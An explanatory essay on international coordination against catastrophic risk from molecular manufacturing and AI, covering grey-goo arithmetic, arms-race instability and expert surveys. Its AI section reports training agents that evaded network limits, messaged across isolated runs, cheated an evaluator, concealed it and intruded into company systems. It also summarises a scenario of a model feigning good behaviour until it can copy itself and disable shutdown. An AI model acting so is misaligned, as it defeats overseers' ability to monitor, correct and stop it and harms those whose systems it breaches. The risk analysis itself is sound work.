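# International coordination on catastrophic and existential risk from nanotechnology and AI

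## What counts as nanotechnology, AI and catastrophic risk here

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do tasks that otherwise require human thought. Most uses of both are ordinary and beneficial. Since about 2000, however, a small group of philosophers, engineers and lawyers has argued that advanced forms of either technology could cause a global disaster, and that no government could protect its people by regulating only within its own borders. International coordination on these risks includes anything governments do together in response, from sharing laboratory results to inspecting one another's facilities. Companies already sell the kind of AI that worries these writers, but nobody has yet built the corresponding kind of nanotechnology.

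### Catastrophic and existential risk

The usual definition of a global catastrophic risk is loose. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, apply the term to any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped it, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion in damage would not. They deliberately leave the threshold between these two cases vague. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Spanish flu.

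The worst of these risks are existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The plainest example is an asteroid impact that kills everyone. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), written with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, also includes catastrophes that leave some people alive but unable to rebuild society. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the candidates and asks, for instance, whether the loss that matters is one of potential or of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The answer makes little difference to the design of a treaty, since extinction is the central case either way.

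The difference between catastrophic and existential risk matters because governments can investigate a pandemic afterwards and write better rules, whereas an existential disaster would leave nobody able to do so. Bostrom and Cirkovic conclude that existential risk has to be managed proactively. States therefore can't wait for the first bad accident before regulating, as they usually have with dangerous technology.

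Both definitions also cover risks that may turn out to be imaginary. Most experts think that particle colliders could not cause a global disaster, for example, but Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that as long as anyone can reasonably doubt this, a subjective risk exists, and decisions have to be based on subjective risk. The same reasoning applies to advanced nanotechnology, which may prove impossible to build.

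### Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing

The word "nanotechnology" refers to two things that have little in common except size, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion in policy.

Nanomaterials are materials engineered at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. (A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.) The UK government, in *The Use of Metal and Non-metal Nanomaterials in Consumer Products* (2024), found no single definition that all countries agree on. Under European chemicals law, as described by BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, a substance is in "nanoform" if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

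Small particles behave differently from the same substance in bulk, largely because a larger share of their atoms is on the surface, where they are free to react. About one atom in ten million is on the surface of a cubic centimetre of material, compared with 80 per cent in a cubic nanometre. Quantum effects also change how very small particles conduct electricity and absorb light. Manufacturers use these properties in ordinary products. Zinc oxide blocks ultraviolet light but leaves a chalky film on the skin; grinding it finely enough makes the film much less visible, and it still blocks the light. Silver particles keep bacteria off textiles, and carbon black colours mascara.

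A Danish database lists consumer products whose makers say they contain nanomaterials or are based on nanotechnology. It grew from 1,206 entries in 2012 to 5,224 in 2021. The count is rough because some makers advertise products as "nano" when they contain no nanomaterials, and others use nanomaterials without mentioning them. In 2016 the database's team could not name the material in almost half of the entries. Still, these products have been on sale for two decades. Their hazards, such as fibres that workers might inhale, resemble those of other chemicals.

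Molecular manufacturing, which its advocates also call atomically precise manufacturing, is a different proposal to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the central device, the assembler, as a machine that can build a large range of three-dimensional structures to atomic precision, given a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy. The fear is that such a machine might build weapons cheaply or build copies of itself.

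Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, objects to some popular versions of it. He told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that "atom by atom" is technically inaccurate and that the concept does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. His technical book *Nanosystems* proposes something narrower but still very ambitious, machines that position reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre and each carry out more than a million operations a second. "Atom by atom" is still usable as shorthand if it is not taken to mean that a machine could make anything.

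The best evidence of how far away this is comes from experiments in 2026 with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument whose fine probe can sense and move single atoms on a surface. In the new "inverted" arrangement, specially designed molecules on the surface act as the tools, and the workpiece is the end of the probe, which is lowered to meet them. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, used this method to add carbon atoms to a silicon crystal and remove silicon atoms from it at chosen positions, as reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026). Kirby and Freitas (2026) placed carbon structures on silicon with the same precision in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They describe reliably building extended structures upward from a surface as a key challenge for the field.

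Even Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a favourable account of this work, classes the results as neither a molecular assembler nor a medical nanorobot. The experiments show that designed molecular tools can repeatedly make and break chosen chemical bonds, which it was once reasonable to doubt. They are far from achieving a million operations a second, and even further from producing a factory. The kind of molecular manufacturing that raises catastrophic concern does not exist as of December 2026.

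### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so any description of it needs a date. The models are general-purpose because a single one can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemical reaction, unlike older systems that only played chess or only traded shares.

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a September 2014 policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, described AI with human breadth as existing only in very primitive forms. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are among the companies building frontier models as of December 2026, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reprints it with their names. The signatures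 don't show how likely extinction is, but they make it hard to treat the worry as one held only by outsiders. By November 2026, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) could cite a first round of joint experiments and shared testing tools addressing the danger of AI being used in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it noted that participation in international assessments of frontier risks remained limited.

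The feared outcomes include misuse, where a person directs a model to do harm, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### The ladder of coordination

"Coordination" is a broad term, and proposals that sound alike often require very different things of governments. The forms of coordination can be ranked by how much of its freedom to act alone a state gives up.

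1. Exchange of information. Governments tell one another what they are doing. The OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) is a pure case. In it, members of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, set out a year of national work on the safety of such materials. Canada, for example, listed twelve assessments of substances that are, or could be, made at the nanoscale. No other country has to do anything about what it reads there.

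2. Shared scientific assessment. Governments adopt a common reading of the evidence, or at least a common method of testing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the familiar model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar for AI and weapons of mass destruction, with international bodies developing common benchmarks and aligning the way countries assess threats. A proposed UN Office on Strategic Threats would belong mainly on this step.

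3. Soft law. These are declarations, standards and guidelines that states follow without a legal duty. The European Commission's recommended definition of a nanomaterial, issued in 2011 and revised in 2022, shows the weakness of the form even inside a close union. When the EU came to revise its rules on novel foods, the OECD document records, the European Parliament did not approve a change to match the recommendation, and the food sector kept its old definition.

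4. Binding treaty. States accept legal duties, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposes a treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together.

5. An international body with powers of inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has one, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit declared sites. The biological convention has no equivalent, which is the practical difference between this step and the one below it. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims at the top of the ladder. It calls for coordination that takes in every relevant company and government, in order to halt a race toward AI far more capable than people.

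An organisation can operate on different steps for different technologies. The chemical weapons body can inspect a chemical plant, but its early work on AI has included hosting a workshop, which is information exchange. An institution's strength in one field is therefore little evidence of how strongly it governs a new technology, so it makes sense to assess each forum by what it can do about the particular risk.

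### How the two technologies came to share a literature

Concern about nanotechnology is older than concern about AI. The physicist Richard Feynman raised the idea of engineering at very small scales in a 1959 lecture. In his mid-1980s book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler promised abundance from molecular machines but also warned that self-copying ones might destroy the biosphere. He then started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. Readers outside that circle had little reason to connect nanotechnology with AI.

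In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the connection between AI and nanotechnology to a wide public in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He grouped robotics (by which he meant intelligent machines), genetic engineering and nanotechnology as a single problem because all three could involve self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a machine or organism that copies itself can turn a small error or a single malicious act into a very large one. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and protected knowledge, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. He thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could use them to kill on a scale once possible only for states.

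Joy then argued that defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against, and that escape into space would leave most people behind. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies, with checks like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale.

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not happened by 2020. His claim that large facilities would be unnecessary does not fit frontier AI well, since companies train these models in very large data centres. His worry about commerce has held up better. He saw that private firms, more than government laboratories, would develop these technologies, and that civilian and military uses would be hard to separate, so any system of checks would conflict with trade secrecy.

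Bostrom turned the same concern into a field of study two years later. His 2002 paper defined existential risk and ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability with mistaken goals, came fourth. An accident with self-copying nanomachines, the "grey goo" of popular accounts, came sixth, because Bostrom thought careful engineering could prevent it. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. The occasion may also have influenced it, since the paper grew out of a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering, according to a note by Bostrom in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*.

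Besides ranking risks, the paper described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, which benefits all countries whether or not they help pay for it, and called for an international framework to share the cost. For example, Bostrom doubted that anyone would be much safer if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few less scrupulous ones developed it anyway.

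For about a decade, work on catastrophic risk treated nanotechnology and AI together. Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume had chapters on both, and a 2014 Future of Humanity Institute brief discussed atomically precise manufacturing and general AI on the same page, arguing that governments should address such unprecedented risks as one class. Later lists separated them. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project gave AI, but not nanotechnology, its own heading among the leading existential risks, though it did not intend its list to be exhaustive. The 2023 statement listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war and omitted nanotechnology. By then AI was a product with hundreds of millions of users, while molecular manufacturing was still a proposal. The case for treating them together therefore rests largely on arguments made before either technology reached its present form, and it needs testing again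 now that AI is advancing quickly and researchers have demonstrated the first controlled bond-by-bond construction in the laboratory.

How much of that case holds up depends on the answers to three questions. Why would a danger that starts in one country's laboratories be every country's problem, and why would states acting alone do too little about it? How do governments and international bodies divide the work in late 2026, and what work does nobody do? If they wanted to coordinate across technologies, would they set up an office, a treaty, a common inspection system, or some mixture of these?

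## How molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe

Nobody has built a molecular factory, so every account of how one could cause a disaster is a calculation or a scenario. Two scenarios dominate the literature. In one, machines that copy themselves escape control and consume living matter. In the other, governments use molecular factories to make weapons so quickly that peace between them becomes hard to keep. The first scenario attracted the early attention and is still the popular image of the risk, but the case for worrying about weapons has held up better.

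### The proposed machines

In molecular manufacturing, a machine would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen place on a workpiece and let it bond there. Chemists today usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting random motion bring them together, and they control the result by choosing the ingredients and conditions.

In an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, introduced by Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), Drexler described a "nanofactory" that would fit on a desktop. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices for assembly, and computers would direct the work. The nanofactory could make products large enough to hold in the hand, and it could also make another nanofactory.

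Molecular manufacturing is expected to be fast because its parts are small. Drexler estimates that a moving part a million times smaller can operate a million times as often, so a factory's output per kilogram of its own weight rises by the same factor. A factory that quickly makes its own weight in products can also quickly make more factories, and both scenarios depend on that ability.

### Runaway replication

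In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler estimated that a self-copying machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. If the machine placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium divides under good conditions. Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

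Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. If only the original machine did any building, it would make 36 copies. But every copy also builds copies, so the population doubles each round:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines. If the atoms are mostly carbon, each machine weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and together they weigh little more than a milligram. After about 18 hours they would weigh a tonne. Another eleven hours of doubling would bring them to roughly 10^15 kilograms, about as much as all the carbon in living things. Nearly all the damage would happen in the last few doublings, which is why Drexler feared that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

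The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every machine always has molecules to build with, energy to run on and somewhere to shed its heat. Drexler's example begins in a bottle of chemicals, where the supplies would soon run out. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000) was the first quantitative study of what might happen outside the bottle. Freitas, then a scientist at the Texas company Zyvex, wrote it partly in response to the discussion started by Joy's *Wired* essay. He uses "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the environment, the scenario most people call grey goo.

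Freitas first considered a case worse than Drexler's, with no limits on growth, and added limits afterward. In the first case, a single machine of about 70 million atoms copies itself in 100 seconds, and its descendants could consume the world's living matter in a little over two hours.

The machines could operate only where they had enough energy. Natural radioactivity in ordinary rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas designs for nanomachines typically need at least 100,000 watts. Plants and animals are a much better source. On land, living matter holds about ten times as much usable energy per square metre as sunlight delivers in an eight-hour day, and it contains the carbon needed to build the machines. The fear is therefore about the biosphere rather than the planet's crust. Even the biosphere might not supply enough energy, because a machine made of diamond-like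 material stores more chemical energy than the plants it was made from.

A shortage of some elements would slow the copying further. In the designs available in 2000, sulphur made up 4 to 8 per cent of a machine's weight, compared with only about 0.2 per cent of the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each round of copying take up to 41 times longer. This is a weak safeguard, since it applies only to what Freitas called primitive designs, and a designer could probably avoid most of the scarce elements.

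Distance is also a weak safeguard, at least against a deliberate attack. Machines drifting on the wind from one laboratory would take about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would shorten that to six hours.

Waste heat is the limit that matters most. Freitas's main estimate is that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules of heat. A large enough population would warm the whole surface of the Earth, which can shed heat only by radiating it into space. He therefore calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the machines consume the second half of the biosphere:

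t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the heat released during that doubling, T is the highest average surface temperature allowed, and R is the Earth's radius. ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and S is the power arriving from the Sun. The denominator is the spare capacity to shed heat.

If the machines completed their last doubling in less than about twelve days, Earth's average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. Machines that kept the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish.

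Heat would slow the machines' exponential growth early. Freitas gave the example of machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds but must keep the average temperature below 27°C. They would have to slow down on reaching about 50 million tonnes, only 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. The roughly 17 further doublings needed to match that mass would then take about seven months, instead of less than half an hour without the heat limit.

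All of this depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. If machines could work with a thousandth of that, the last doubling could again take as little as 1,000 seconds. Freitas knew of no design nearly that efficient, and the higher figure looks like the better guess. Even after billions of years of evolution, living things use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, and a machine able to digest every kind of plant and animal would probably waste energy.

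A more serious weakness is that detecting the machines does not stop them. Freitas concluded that early detection was feasible in every case he examined, but his defence also required somebody to be watching and to have similarly sophisticated counter-machines ready. In one of his cases, airborne machines that use sunlight and carbon from the air could form a complete blanket about three and a half hours after they detectably dimmed the Sun, although sensitive dust monitors might find them sooner.

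He recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, long-term research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, exempting biological replicators and computer simulations. Satellites can watch a country without its consent, but a single laboratory outside a moratorium could release the first machine.

Freitas thought it highly unlikely that anyone would release such a machine by accident, because a machine able to live off the natural environment would take a long and deliberate effort to design. Drexler came to a similar view by thinking about what a manufacturer would want. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Drexler (2004) summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular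 manufacturing.

A free-living replicator has to carry its own instructions, find its own fuel and process whatever materials it encounters. A benchtop factory receives purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside, and stops without them. Production can still grow exponentially, because the factory may build a second one, but that one needs the same supplies. An ordinary manufacturer would therefore have no reason to build a machine that can find its own fuel and materials. This lack of incentive is more reassuring than a safety rule, because a careless firm might ignore a rule.

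People who want to cause harm could still use grey goo deliberately. Altmann (2006) suggested in *Military Nanotechnology* that some states might use the threat of grey goo as a general deterrent, much as strategists in the 1950s imagined a bomb that would contaminate the whole world. Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from competition between states.

### Weapons and an unstable arms race

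*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a draft paper for a talk, makes the fullest early argument about that competition. It starts from the premise that the size of a country's arsenal today depends largely on what the country can afford. If factories could copy themselves and run without workers, technology, raw materials and energy would limit arsenals instead. Gubrud thought most countries had enough raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history.

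Gubrud then applied two tests of stability from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a side gains a significant advantage by pulling ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a side gains one by moving first. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, since a country that can already destroy its rival gains little from more bombs and can't strike first without being destroyed in return. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises unstable.

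Suppose two countries can each double their production every 1,000 seconds, as in Drexler's example. If one starts an hour after the other, it will be 3.6 doublings behind, and its rival will have about twelve times as many weapons. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might ensure that a surprise attack succeeded. Each government would therefore want to start building as soon as it suspected that the other had started, and a government that knew it had inferior technology might start first and in secret.

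The crisis that followed would be hard to calm. The two sides' machines would mingle at close range in the oceans and in orbit, where there are no borders to separate them, so an attack could begin everywhere at once with almost no warning. Swarms of small sensors would also find missile submarines, which had kept nuclear deterrence stable because they could not be located. Gubrud expected nuclear powers to respond by building more warheads, and he could easily imagine totals in the millions. All countries together had made about 125,000 since 1945. Molecular manufacturing could thus lead to catastrophe by giving countries a reason to start a nuclear war and by producing many of the warheads used in it.

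In 1997, Gubrud saw no race to develop molecular manufacturing because nobody was close to achieving it. He expected one to begin when success seemed perhaps five years away. He thought developing the technology early would cost far more than developing it slightly later, so the winner would lead by a few years at most. During that time, the winner would have to decide whether to stop everyone else by force. As an alternative, Gubrud proposed an international security system with arms control and intrusive checks, which he admitted would need unprecedented cooperation.

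Altmann, a German physicist who works on disarmament, reached much the same conclusion about stability. He called molecular nanotechnology "not imminent" and described its military uses only in general, speculative terms. His main addition concerns how the technology could spread. A state that exported one general-purpose molecular factory with its design files would also be exporting the means to make any number of weapons. If homes and businesses had small factories, even individuals might obtain weapons of mass destruction by copying a program. The damage would be worse than that from a computer virus because nobody can restore the physical world from a backup.

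Altmann's analysis is not independent of Gubrud's, however. His discussion of stability cites Gubrud repeatedly, and he thanks Gubrud for comments on the text. Unlike Gubrud, though, he doubted that massed interceptors or deep shelters could do much to protect a country from nuclear attack. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, also puts a fast arms race leading to global war first in its list of dangers. The agreement among these writers shows that the argument persuades people in the small group that takes the technology seriously.

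Kosal is more sceptical in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, reporting claims that nanotechnology could change the balance of power more than nuclear weapons did, but observing that the promised new class of weapons "remains to be realized". That is fair so far, although Gubrud's prediction is about machines that do not yet exist.

Freitas's heat figure suggests a more direct objection to Gubrud's supposition that a build-up might reach the limits of available matter and energy in as little as a day. If factories also release 100 megajoules for every kilogram they make, producing a million tonnes of hardware in a day would take about 1.2 trillion watts, roughly a third of the world's average electricity output. Early factories would therefore run short of power long before they ran short of carbon, and a build-up would probably take weeks or months. Governments would have time to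 notice and to talk, but also to attack the other side's power stations, so slower production does not remove the incentive to strike first.

Freitas and Altmann also seem to disagree about whether defence could work. Freitas thought defenders would have several advantages, since they can prepare in advance, their machines need not spend time copying themselves, and destroying a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. Altmann saw no sign that defence would dominate, and he worried that an enemy might reprogram the defending machines. Much of this disagreement arises because they had different attackers in mind. Freitas was mostly thinking of replicators that must grow in the wild before they can do much harm. He conceded that once an attacker's machines stop copying and start destroying, only preparation still fully helps the defender. A state's weapons would leave the factory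 ready to destroy. Defence therefore looks promising against grey goo but much less so against a state's arsenal.

### Whether anyone could build it

The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, molecules made only of carbon. He strongly supported nanotechnology research but thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he gave two reasons, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. To control a reaction, a machine would need to hold every atom involved, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too thick to fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers.

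In the letters in Baum's December 2003 feature, Drexler first replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He compared this to how enzymes work. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He added that machines working without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had.

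Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that holding two molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. He calculated that suitable reactions could run millions of times a second, with errors as rare as those of a computer's switches. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would form "a very, very short list".

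Drexler made the better argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that was not Drexler's. Smalley's last objection is much stronger, because only experiments can settle how many reactions a machine can control by position alone, and Drexler answered with theory. Both men also had reasons to care about the public's reaction. Smalley feared that talk of danger would turn people against nanotechnology. Drexler wrote that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself, which is the kind of thinking that Gubrud expected to start a race.

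Three years later the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reviewed the government's nanotechnology programme. It noted that industry already makes fairly complex materials, such as semi-permeable membranes, by self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine placing them. It was cautious about Drexler's more ambitious idea. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reports that the council described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis" and recommended experiments to test the models. This was a sensible recommendation, since the two men had conducted their dispute almost entirely without experiments. The institute, which Drexler co-founded, was fairly pleased with the council's position.

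Some of those experiments have now been done. The 2026 microscope experiments used neither enzymes nor water, and they worked on silicon, one of the materials Smalley had said enzymes could not make. The results show that positional chemistry works for some reactions on a dry surface, but they leave open whether many reactions can be done reliably, which was the last point Smalley raised.

The technology is still far from producing a working replicator. The smallest one Freitas described has about 70 million atoms. An instrument that placed one atom per second without a mistake would take more than two years to build it, whereas Freitas assumed that the machine would copy itself in 100 seconds.

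Another possible route uses molecular machines that work in liquid. In 2003 Drexler suggested making simple ones by self-assembly and using them to build better ones, in stages. Chemists can make molecules that turn or move when triggered, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work, but these molecules are still far from a nanofactory. AI may speed up the design work on either route. Nobody has shown that a nanofactory is impossible, but apart from the microscope experiments, the evidence on feasibility has changed little since the council's review.

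### How likely specialists thought it was

Numerical estimates of the danger are rare. The most quoted come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reports an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for five of these disasters.

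| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The participants considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, and five times as likely as nuclear war. They considered these weapons ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotechnology accident. This matches the order in Bostrom's 2002 ranking, but the agreement adds little evidence, because many participants had probably read it.

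The figures are weak evidence for several other reasons. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are likely to think such risks are high. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered. They left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have pushed the medians up. They also warned of biases, including the tendency to give more weight to dangers that come easily to mind. Above all, nobody in 2008 had any record of molecular factories from which to estimate a probability, and nobody has one now. The survey shows that a group of interested people took nanotechnology weapons very seriously, but it cannot show that 5 per cent is closer to the truth than 0.05 per cent.

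The same people disagreed about what governments should do about technologies such as nanotechnology and AI. Some advised against funding these technologies at all, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have them first. A government that began a crash programme would give its rivals a reason to begin their own.

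## How AI creates risk of its own and could bring nanotechnology closer

Gubrud expected a race for molecular manufacturing to begin once success looked about five years away. In 2026, success still looks much further off. AI could bring molecular manufacturing closer by doing the research. AI could also cause a catastrophe without nanotechnology, and the evidence for that danger became considerably stronger in 2026.

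### AI's own routes to catastrophe

The newest AI systems are often agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around limits on their network access. The agents passed messages between test runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members. The panel based its account on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, which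 evaluates AI models.

In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control. An AI system needs a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to do so. In the summer of 2026, a real system met all three conditions. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

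Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglects an ordinary remedy, corporate liability. Their objection has merit because the panel itself says the immediate lesson is about neglect of basic cybersecurity, and a company controls its test environments. But better security would only have contained the agents. It would not explain why they hid what they had done, which matters because a company can't correct behaviour it doesn't notice.

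Liability also works best inside one legal system, but the effects of these failures cross borders. In September, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Intrusions like these are still a long way from a catastrophe. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how AI could cause one. Developers have been able to rely on people to spot and penalise a model's bad behaviour, but this stops working once people can no longer follow what the model is doing. A model with goals of its own could then behave well until it had copied itself many times and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. They cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which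 just over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that failure to control future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. These estimates are opinions, and there are no past cases to check them against.

The 2026 incident is also evidence about misuse. The agents broke into a working company's systems without being asked, so someone who wanted that result and had a similar model without safeguards might need little hacking skill. The incident is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and practical experience. But the stakes are higher with biological weapons. An engineered pathogen might spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared.

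When the UN panel released its preliminary report in July, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Business Standard, 2026). The lack of a guarantee does not show that any particular attack would work.

States could also go to war over AI even if they keep full control of their own models. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, consider a country that is permanently behind in AI and must either wait or attack its rival's AI programme. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, the country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive suddenly and give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may look like the smaller loss. Gubrud made the same argument about molecular factories, but AI already exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt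 and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a policy of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

The danger depends heavily on what governments believe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite President Trump's public position, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as evidence that the idea of an AI race has taken hold in the United States. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win a war.

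Some analysts doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines or stop missiles. This is reassuring only if leaders agree with him. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as able as people across most mental work, will gain a lasting advantage. That expectation could start a race even if it is false.

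### From faster research to several new weapons

AI could bring nanotechnology closer because it can do research. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. According to the company's account, relayed by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and a computer checked every step. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

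The next step is from AI that does some research to research that goes much faster overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much more research effort this would take, using a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. λ is about 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some duplicate one another's work. β is about 2.4, so discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out.

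For progress to run ten times faster for ten years, fitting a century of it into a decade, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by about 40 per cent a year to offset the increasing difficulty, which adds a further factor of 29 over the ten years. In total, research effort must rise by a factor of roughly 620.

Human research effort grows by only about 4 per cent a year, so people alone could not get near that figure in a decade. AI research effort grows much faster because companies build more computers, make each model more efficient and run more copies. In the more cautious of the two scenarios, research effort grows fivefold each year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. Under the formula, that growth produces more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary rate.

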